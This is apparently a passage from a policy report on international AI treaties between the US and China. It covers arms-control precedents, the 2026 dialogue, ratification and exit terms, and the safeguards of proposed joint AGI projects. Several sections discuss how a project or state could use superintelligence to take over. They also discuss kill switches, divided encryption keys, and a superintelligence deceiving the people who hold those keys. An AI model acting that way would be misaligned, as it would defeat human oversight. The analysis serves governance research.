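The United States and the Soviet Union later cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons, submitting matching drafts of the NPT in 1967. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from anyone else. They consider a broad AI agreement unlikely until the major powers likewise agree on what stability means and how restraint would benefit them.

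Rivals can accept limits without being equals. In 1967 the United States had nearly four times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, but both countries were vulnerable, because the smaller Soviet arsenal could still have destroyed American cities.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a clearer counterexample. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan had wanted 70% of the American total but accepted 60%. American codebreakers had learned from the Japanese delegation's telegrams that it would settle for that.

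Japan had good reasons to accept a smaller fleet than America's. It could not afford to match American shipbuilding, and the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications at most of their bases in the western Pacific. The American fleet also had to guard two oceans, and if it kept two-fifths of its battleships in the Atlantic, the two navies would be equal in the Pacific. The treaty held down the number of battleships for more than a decade, but navies began competing to build cruisers, whose numbers it did not limit.

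The NPT gives its members unequal rights, and more than 180 countries without nuclear weapons have accepted them. Many of these countries had no realistic prospect of a bomb or lived under an American or Soviet guarantee. The two superpowers also accepted unequal limits on each other. Their first agreement on offensive missiles, in 1972, allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States 1,054, but the Americans had more bombers and more warheads per missile.

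A government can therefore accept a smaller share if it still feels safe with it. Suppose the United States and China fixed their largest permitted training runs in the Washington ratio of five to three, and training methods improved threefold a year in both countries. China would reach each level of capability later than the United States by

log(5/3) / log(3) = 0.46 years, or about five and a half months

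That is close to the seven-month average lag that Finke cites, so China would be agreeing to roughly its present position. It might accept that if it thought a lead of a few months would never matter much. If it expected those months to decide who dominates the world, even a ratio of ten to nine would be hard to accept. The Washington treaty could give Japan local equality because battleships can't be in two oceans at once, but copies of an AI model can run anywhere.

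An equal limit has the opposite problem, since the United States would have to give up its lead. Chris McGuire's plan to widen the lead first would leave it with more to give up.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026 produced two modest agreements on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the governments' statements side by side. The White House text announces a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". China's statement has the same two items but calls them a channel for AI incidents and an AI dialogue, with the next exchange "in November".

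The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so its dialogue with China is not specifically about machines that far exceed humans. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese statement doesn't use it.

The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thought the emphasis on working-level contact might make the relationship depend less on the two presidents.

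Neither statement explained how the AI channel would work. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what a report would contain. In mid-November the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). An alert also depends on a company telling its government in time, but OpenAI did not notice signs of its agents' attack on Hugging Face until six days after it had ended.

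The most specific account of what the Chinese side wanted came from a Chinese commentary account, Yuyuan Tantian, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which spoke to people close to the negotiations. It expected the November exchange to take up three subjects:

- a common definition of a major risk and of a serious loss of control
- which incidents each country must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it doesn't
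- a larger role for other countries

The second item would go well beyond a hotline, because consequences for failing to report would make reporting closer to an obligation than a courtesy. Describing American aims on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models and wanted a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

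Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, carried in Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination on AI's security risks so that AI always remains under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The scope of this agreement is unclear because he referred at one point to "any military decisions" and at another only to major operations. The Chinese account mentions human control but no military agreement.

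It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November exchange. The presidents' meeting was a separate event, and neither the Chinese account nor Bessent's remarks mention a session of the dialogue. On 24 November, an article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese magazine Caixin still had a caption describing the exchange as set for that month. Abiri wanted a later round to discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

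### Why these are confidence-building measures

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classifies the September agreements as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. In her view, they aren't arms control because they don't restrain either country's AI development, change the balance of AI power, or include verification or enforcement.

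Lonergan sees a basis for such steps because the US and Chinese governments both fear some military uses of AI, particularly in decisions about nuclear weapons. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use those weapons. But both governments also want the military advantages of AI, and Lonergan quotes Donald Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

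The competition continued around the Shenzhen meeting. Three days before it, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in other countries, AsiaOne reported. On the day of the meeting, Trump said he opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That position would still allow a bilateral deal, but not one that other countries had to join.

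Confidence-building measures can come before real limits. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and signed their first limits on strategic weapons in 1972. A nine-year delay starting in 2026 would put the first US-China limits on AI in 2035. That would be too late if Amodei's or Kokotajlo's forecasts are even roughly right.

The US government also made an accord with AI companies on 29 September 2026. It is not a treaty, so it creates no international obligations for the United States or China and does not bind Chinese companies. At most, it could give American negotiators some domestic rules to offer as a starting point.

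### Getting a treaty through the US Senate

Under the US Constitution, the president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present agree. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it. The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5 in 1988 and New START by 71 to 26 in 2010. But in 1999 it rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, with 48 in favour and 51 against, although the United States had led the effort to negotiate it.

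Presidents often avoid this vote by making an executive agreement. Under international law such an agreement can bind the country as firmly as a treaty does. It comes in two main forms:

| Route | Approval needed in Washington | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of senators present | INF Treaty, 1987 |
| Agreement approved by Congress | A majority in each house | First US-Soviet limits on offensive missiles, 1972 |
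| Agreement on the president's own authority | None | Paris climate agreement, which Barack Obama joined in 2016 |

A US president probably couldn't join a strict AI agreement on executive authority alone. A 1961 law requires a treaty or the approval of Congress before the executive commits the country to limit its armaments in a militarily significant way. Lawyers could argue over whether a commercial data centre is an armament. But the government would also need powers to close private clusters, restrict research and punish violators, and some of these would require new laws however the president joined the agreement.

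Approval by Congress is the most plausible alternative to a Senate supermajority, though it isn't necessarily easy to get. When Congress approved the 1972 missile limits, it accepted an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson asking that future treaties not leave the United States with lower levels of strategic forces than the Soviet Union. Legislators may object to unequal limits even when both governments find them acceptable.

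Xi could be confident that China would ratify the treaty, because the Communist Party controls the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which decides on ratification. Chinese leaders would have more reason to worry that the United States would later withdraw. Obama joined the Paris Agreement without a Senate vote, Trump left it, Biden rejoined and Trump left again. Senate approval offers only limited protection against withdrawal. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty by 88 votes to 2, but George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002 without asking the Senate.

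A 30-year treaty would span about seven new US presidential terms. If each carried a 10% chance of withdrawal, the chance of the United States staying in throughout would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%. A domestic law that kept the limits in force after a withdrawal until Congress repealed them would improve those odds.

### Why a government would keep its word

Finke assumes that the parties could not physically stop each other from breaking an agreement and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A government that expects to deal with the same rival for many years can lose more by cheating than it gains, even in a prisoner's dilemma.

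Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 a year to each country, mutual racing is worth 1, and a country that cheats gets 4 in the first year. The rival then discovers the cheating, and both race from then on. Let δ be how much a government values next year compared with this one. Suppose also that the cheater has a chance *w* of gaining a permanent advantage before its rival can respond, which would keep its payoff at 4 for ever. It should keep the agreement if

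δ × (1 − *w*) ≥ 1/3

With δ at 0.9, the government should comply if *w* is below about 63%. If a permanent advantage were worth 10 a year, the threshold would fall to about 21%.

Ordinary treaties rely on the threat of future retaliation, which loses its force if one successful violation can decide the whole contest. Faster detection helps by making such a violation less likely to succeed. A treaty is also easier to keep when its limits are set well below the dangerous level, because a cheater then has further to go before its advantage is permanent.

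### How earlier treaties handled exit

Finke surveys the exit terms of eight arrangements, counting the ozone convention and its protocol as one. Most let a party leave if it states that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and in practice the party decides for itself whether they have.

| Agreement | Duration | Terms for leaving | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| START, 1991 | 15 years, extendable | Six months' notice after extraordinary events | Expired in 2009 |
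| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years' notice, no reason needed | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| NPT, 1968 | 25 years, then extended indefinitely | Three months' notice after extraordinary events | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | 12 months' notice after extraordinary events, and no exit during an armed conflict | Nobody has left |
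| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months' notice after extraordinary events | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months' notice after extraordinary events | Nobody has left, but members accuse each other of cheating |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Unlimited | One year's notice, after the first three years | The United States left twice |
| Vienna ozone convention, 1985, and Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Unlimited | One year's notice, after the first four years | Nobody has left |

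Finke lists six months' notice for the NPT, but the treaty's Article X requires three.

No country has withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, but that doesn't show that its members comply, because a country that can cheat without much risk of discovery has no need to leave. The Soviet Union stayed in while running a huge secret weapons programme, as Boris Yeltsin later admitted.

Leaving out an exit clause would not make a treaty permanent either. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties normally forbids withdrawal from such a treaty, but it allows a party to leave if circumstances have changed fundamentally in a way nobody foresaw. Finke thinks a government might invoke this exception if a country outside the treaty came close to building more advanced AI than the members had.

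### When to relax the limits

None of the eight agreements includes a test for deciding when its goal has been met and its parties can stop. An AI treaty needs such a test if governments mean it to be temporary. Finke compares several ways to decide when to raise a compute limit.

The simplest way to end the treaty's limits is to set a fixed date, followed by a vote on renewal. Everyone can tell when the date arrives, but it has no connection to whether AI has become safe, and companies could spend the wait preparing to race. A treaty could instead relax its limits after a period without serious AI incidents. That would be weak evidence of safety, because the stronger systems that follow may not behave as well as the weaker ones allowed under the treaty. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an incident on purpose.

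Progress in safety research is closer to what matters. A council of experts could judge whether researchers had solved specific problems, such as explaining a capable model's outputs in terms of features people understand. Finke prefers this to asking the council for an overall probability of catastrophe, because governments may disagree with how it weighs extinction against, say, unemployment. Members could also wait for a single supervised international project to take over development, but any country whose participation was essential could then keep everyone else waiting.

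He recommends imposing limits immediately and working out the test for lifting them during the first five years. Governments took a similar two-stage approach to the ozone layer, where the 1985 convention committed them mainly to research and the 1987 protocol added binding cuts. If the parties could not agree on a test after five years, they could extend the AI agreement for two more years or end it.

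Extending Finke's agreement requires consent, so a country that wanted to race could refuse every proposed test and wait for the limits to lapse. Under the MIRI draft, the limits stay until both the United States and China agree to lift them, so the more cautious country can keep them in place. A government that doubts the danger would therefore find Finke's agreement easier to sign.

Under either version, members would have to keep lowering the compute limit, because a fixed limit would become less strict as efficiency improved. If efficiency tripled every year, the same amount of compute would be 243 times as effective after five years.

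### The four-month notice period

A member usually has to give notice before withdrawing, and Finke recommends a notice period of four months. In his example, a country outside the treaty was far behind but has just acquired enough chips to train a model at the permitted limit, and is starting to build a data centre. The members want to be free to resume development before that country can overtake them.

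He assumes that the limit is roughly what one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site would take 12 months, and the fastest completed frontier data centre took about four. If an outsider built a site in four months and members gave notice of withdrawal when construction began, a four-month notice period would end as the site opened. Under the MIRI draft's 12-month period, the outsider could train for eight months before members were free to leave. A four-month notice period is fairly short by historical standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study by Koremenos and Nau.

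This reasoning works only if the compute limit is high. At the speed the MIRI draft assumes, about 390 Nvidia H100s could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in a month, and an outsider could install that many in an existing building. No reasonable notice period would be short enough, so members would have to stop the outsider from getting the chips.

A notice period also protects the members who stay. If China announced that it was leaving, the United States would want enough time to find out why, negotiate and prepare. Four months is little time for that, and a government could plan its departure in secret before giving notice. A treaty might set a short notice period when inspectors confirm that an outsider is close to the limit and a longer one for any other withdrawal. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if every country capable of frontier AI had joined.

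### States that refuse to join

A treaty doesn't bind a country that stays out, and the benefits of staying out grow as other countries limit their AI work. If the United States and China stopped theirs, researchers and investors might move to whichever country still allowed it.

A treaty can start without every major power if its terms allow it. The NPT took effect once the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other countries had ratified it, and France and China joined only in 1992. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force because it needs ratification by 44 named countries, and nine of those ratifications are still missing. An AI treaty that waited for every country with a data centre would probably never take effect either. One that began with the United States, China and the main suppliers of chips and chip-making machines could control most of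 what a newcomer needs from the start.

The Montreal Protocol is the most successful example of a treaty drawing in outsiders. It restricts trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer members pay for substitutes. China and India joined soon afterwards, and every UN member eventually did. An AI treaty could similarly combine restrictions on chip sales with access to approved models for medicine, education and industry. This offer would be less attractive than the protocol's, because the substitutes did the same job as the banned chemicals, while a weaker AI model may not do the same job as a banned one.

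If trade pressure failed, the members would have to tolerate the outsider, leave the treaty themselves or use force. Using force against India, Russia or another nuclear power would be far more dangerous than using it against a small state with one large data centre.

The United States and China also disagree about who should write the rules. In September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance but would keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's Japanese service (2026). A bilateral agreement that other countries could join later would fit both positions better than a global conference, though countries with no part in the drafting might resent it, as many resent the NPT.

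### Signs that agreement is becoming possible

Governments can make friendly statements after summits without committing to anything. A better early sign of commitment would be regular meetings attended by technical staff, followed by a published definition of the incidents each country must report. The first actual incident report would be an even stronger sign, especially if a government disclosed an embarrassing failure that its rival had not already discovered.

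The two countries could then let each other's experts test a model or inspect a data centre. One visit to a site chosen by the host would prove little about cheating, but it would show that officials could agree on what inspectors may see, which Baruch's negotiations never achieved.

A stronger sign would be a limit that required both governments to give something up, such as a cap on the next generation of training runs. Supporters in the United States would also need enough votes in Congress and a president willing to ask for them. A Chinese offer to accept short-notice inspections would be as significant, because China guards its chip supply closely.

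Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) already see the new chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal as tests of the improved relationship. If officials keep meeting about AI during a serious dispute over trade or Taiwan, that will be better evidence that the dialogue can last than anything the presidents sign while relations are good.

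## Does a treaty limit concentrated power or create it?

Governments that agreed to limit AI would have to give somebody the power to enforce the limits, and whoever had that power could misuse it. Without a treaty, whichever company or country built superintelligence first might gain even more power.

### How AI could concentrate power without a treaty

Companies already make decisions about AI that affect the public. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, argues that a few private firms are setting the rules for how Americans read, deliberate and decide, and that citizens have no say in those rules. This influence is still far from government. The English East India Company, by contrast, had about 200,000 soldiers in the early 1800s and ruled much of India until the British government took over its territories in 1858. No AI company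 has an army, and in June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its best models with a single order.

Very capable AI would be more dangerous in a government's hands, because a government already has police and soldiers. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. When the leaders of the Moscow coup of August 1991 wanted to storm the Russian parliament building, an elite KGB unit refused to take part, and the coup collapsed within three days. *Liberty by Design* argues that automation would remove this check, along with the employees who turn down unethical tasks and the whistleblowers who alert the public. Developers could train AI to refuse unlawful orders, but whoever controlled the training could remove those refusals.

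*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) identifies three groups that might seize an automated army: foreign enemies, people at the companies that built it, and leaders already in office. Hackers might not only disable the army but also gain control of its weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think a country or company could turn a temporary lead in AI into permanent dominance by peaceful means, such as filing patents on a huge scale or shaping regulation in its favour.

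No government has replaced most of its soldiers and officials with AI, so these are predictions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that concentrated power does not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment also has to explain why courts, elections or rivals would fail to correct the abuse. This is easiest to explain for superintelligence, which might let its owner overpower all of them at once.

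### How the first project could become a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note that William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar present as work in progress, describes how the board of an AI project could become a world government in practice, even if nobody intended to create one. Suppose a project builds AGI and can make it do what people intend. The project must decide whose instructions the AI will follow, and the obvious choice is its own governing board. If the AI then quickly became superintelligent, the board might be able to automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from building a rival system. The board could choose to hand power back to governments, but nobody could make it do so.

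How likely this is depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and whether the project can manage without outside suppliers. If James Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive advanced AI, the board could not safely disarm everyone, but it might still dominate trade and technology.

MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely to reach this position, because its own government could monitor it and take it over. Other countries might restrain a national project by threatening war or withholding chip-making equipment. A project run by several governments would be harder for outsiders to restrain, because it could include the whole chip supply chain and would have fewer powerful enemies. MacAskill and Hadshar still prefer a joint project, because its members could resist if one of them became authoritarian. The project's internal rules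 are therefore extremely important, since members would have to restrain each other after outsiders had lost much of their ability to intervene.

### How enforcement could be abused

A government could use the powers the MIRI draft gives it over chips, research and researchers to harass critics or favour companies owned by its friends. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence could bring an unprecedented concentration of power, with few ways to prevent permanent authoritarian rule. They expect that safeguards could prevent misuse where the treaty expands a government's power at home.

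They are probably right about which danger is larger, but the safeguards would work better in some countries than in others. *Locked Down* recommends that governments share power over AI security between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and with outside organisations. The United States could do this, but in China the Communist Party controls the agencies, the legislature and most of the organisations that might check them, so dividing power there would achieve much less.

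Foreign inspection teams can also be used for spying. In January 1999 American officials said that US spies had worked undercover on the United Nations teams searching Iraq for banned weapons. Their presence supported Iraq's complaint that the inspections served American intelligence. Washington and Beijing would both worry about who was on a team inspecting their data centres.

### Haves and have-nots

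India never accepted the NPT's division between five nuclear powers and everyone else. After its nuclear tests in 1998, Jaswant Singh, soon to be its foreign minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid". Ten years later the main nuclear exporters exempted India from their ban on nuclear sales to countries without full inspections, though it had neither joined the NPT nor given up its nuclear weapons. Countries that had accepted the treaty's restrictions could reasonably conclude that the rules were less strict for a country with a large market and powerful supporters.

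Hatz reports the same complaint about AI proposals that rely on a club of technologically advanced states, because such a club could deepen divisions between countries. The proposals differ in what they offer excluded countries in return. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" promises to share the benefits of AI widely. The MIRI draft lets any country join under the same training limits but leaves the most important decisions to the United States and China.

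In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill makes the most detailed offer to countries outside the project. They would be "in good standing" if they carried out no unauthorised training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and did not attack members. Those in good standing would receive a share of the profits, limited access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, and a fair share of newly valuable resources. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty.

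Most outside countries would receive a modest share of the profits. MacAskill reserves 10% of the project's shares for countries in good standing, with half divided equally and half by population. India would get about 1%, while the United States, with less than a quarter of India's population, would get 52%. The promise about sovereignty would be worth far more than the money if members kept it, but outsiders couldn't enforce it against a project that had superintelligence.

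### Who could abuse each arrangement

| Arrangement | Who could abuse it, and how | Who could stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Ban with inspectors, as in the MIRI draft | The United States and China could agree to exempt themselves. Any member could misuse its policing powers at home | Either power could withhold its consent from an exemption. At home, only courts, legislatures and the public |
| Single international project, as in MacAskill's design | The host government or the project's managers could take control of its AI | Other members, if they could shut down the data centres in time |
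| Club of leading states, as in "Chips for Peace" | Members could withhold chips to force concessions from outsiders | Members that broke ranks, or outsiders that made their own chips |

A ban leaves the least for anyone to capture, because its governing body has inspectors and records but no superintelligence. But it leaves the world's AI chips in place, so a country that broke the agreement might build superintelligence quickly, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. If members destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, which would give others much longer to intervene. The ban would then protect better against a takeover, but it would be more expensive and so harder to negotiate.

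A single project would reduce competition, but it would put the most powerful AI in one organisation. A club could do less damage if somebody captured it, since its members would keep separate projects. But they might keep racing each other unless the club limited its members' development as well as outsiders'. The collection by Kreps and colleagues includes a proposal for an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. Such a cartel might reduce military rivalry among its members, but outsiders would still have no vote.

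### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill models his project on Intelsat, which the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. His project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and eventually superintelligence, and members would stop frontier training outside it. He hopes that a near-monopoly would let the project pause for months at a dangerous moment without anyone overtaking it.

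The founding countries have only about 9% of the world's population. MacAskill calls the arrangement unjust to most of humanity but thinks the United States would reject a global democracy. He and Hadshar also argue that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people increases the number represented by eight orders of magnitude, while including all 8 billion adds less than two more. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be good, compared with 31% in the countries likeliest to join. The orders-of-magnitude argument shows why almost any democracy is better than a dictator, but not that the other 91% of people can safely leave their interests to the founders.

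The voting rules would give the United States a great deal of control, because its 52% of the shares would be enough to decide most questions alone. The other founders would together hold 15%, countries in good standing 10%, and buyers the remaining 23%. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or setting limits on the principles the AI follows, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

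Requiring the founders' consent is essential because companies could buy shares but could not vote. If they bought the full 23%, the United States would hold at least 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5% of the votes, which is a two-thirds majority by itself. MacAskill includes the founders' consent in his summary of the design, but his draft treaty text omits it, so under that text the United States could then amend the treaty alone. Under either version, it could block any penalty against itself, since enforcement counts as a major decision.

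MacAskill proposes other safeguards besides votes. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also, if technically feasible, encrypt its models and divide the key so that unlocking them required six founders. Encryption would protect a stored model better than one in use, because a computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it. A host government that seized a working data centre might be able to copy the model before anyone used a kill switch.

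### Constitutional limits on superintelligence

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Bounding Power* that people are secure only if they avoid both anarchy, in which nobody restrains violence, and hierarchy, in which one ruler controls it. We can judge these designs by how well they guard against both an AI race, which risks anarchy, and a captured AI project, which risks hierarchy.

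Deudney (2016) distinguishes world government from a world state in *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, an interview about nuclear weapons. He would have countries restrain each other while they reduced their arsenals and made them slower to use, without putting one central authority in charge of the weapons. A global agency might hold part of the launch codes and release that part only under agreed conditions, so it could prevent a launch but not order one.

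A ban on superintelligence fits this model better than a joint project does, because a ban is meant to keep anyone from having the power. MacAskill's divided key also resembles Deudney's launch codes. But a superintelligence, unlike a warhead, might persuade or deceive the people who held the key.

Deudney and Devanshu Singh extended this constitutional approach to superintelligence in their 2024 essay "Bounding Superpowers". Katzke and Futerman cite the essay to support their doubt that superintelligence is compatible with democracy at all, because it might be too powerful for any institution to limit. In that case, they write, the best possible result might be "enlightened despotism". If they are right, good voting rules could make a joint project safer during development but might not restrain the superintelligence it produced, which is a strong reason to prefer a ban.

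### Which safeguards answer which worry

Dividing authority is the best protection against a takeover, but only if the rules make dangerous actions hard to start and easy to stop. *The Enlightened Absolutists* traces the principle to Polybius, who credited Rome's stability to consuls, senate and assemblies that could check each other. The MIRI draft applies the principle unevenly. The rule that stops the United States or China from loosening the limits alone also lets either country block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, short-notice inspections go ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop them. An AI treaty could copy that rule, though the convention's members requested no such inspections in its first 25 years.

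Kill switches should also be easy to use, but not so easy that one nervous leader can shut everything down. Suppose each of nine founders had a 2% chance a year of using a switch without good reason. If any one of them could act alone, the chance of at least one false shutdown would be about 17% a year. If three had to act together, and their mistakes were independent, it would be about 0.06%. Any three of the other eight founders could still stop an American takeover.

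Voting weights can make an agreement fairer, though no formula satisfies everyone. MacAskill and Hadshar reject one vote per country because a citizen of a small state would have far more influence than an American. They also reject one vote per person, because AI might let countries create digital citizens or raise children with robots, and the country with the fastest-growing population could take control. They would fix the weights instead, which prevents such a takeover but could leave the weights badly out of date.

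An expiry date would address both that problem and the complaint about a frozen ranking. Intelsat is an encouraging example. The United States began with 61% of the votes, but the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped any member at 40%. MacAskill would similarly replace his interim rules within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. But satellites did not give the United States the means to dominate its partners before the renegotiation. If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, five years could be far too long. The project's members should renegotiate before training a system that might reach AGI, and stop if they cannot agree. Automatic expiry would be riskier for a ban, because it could restart the race.

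Strict limits on inspectors mainly address spying and abuse at home. A treaty could restrict inspectors to counting chips and checking declared work, require teams of mixed nationality, and let companies appeal to a court when inspectors ask for more. These rules would not stop a government that already had soldiers inside a data centre.

### Signs that a treaty body was becoming dangerous

A ban's governing body needs some computing power to test monitoring equipment, but would have little reason to own a cluster large enough to train a frontier model. If it started buying one, members should take the purchase as seriously as they would a rival state's. Repeated emergency orders would be another warning sign. The MIRI draft lets a technical director change the limits for 30 days, and a director who kept renewing the same change would be making permanent rules alone.

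Members could check inspection records for bias. If inspectors visited one bloc's sites three times as often as another's, after adjusting for the number of chips at each, the treaty body should have to explain why. Members should also look at who gets exemptions and whether one country's intelligence service supplies most of the body's staff.

The clearest test for a joint project would be an unannounced drill in which the founding countries other than the United States tried to shut down a data centre on American soil. If the United States delayed them, or the project's managers found a reason to cancel the drill, the other founders would know they could not rely on the shutdown switches and should refuse to unlock the next model.
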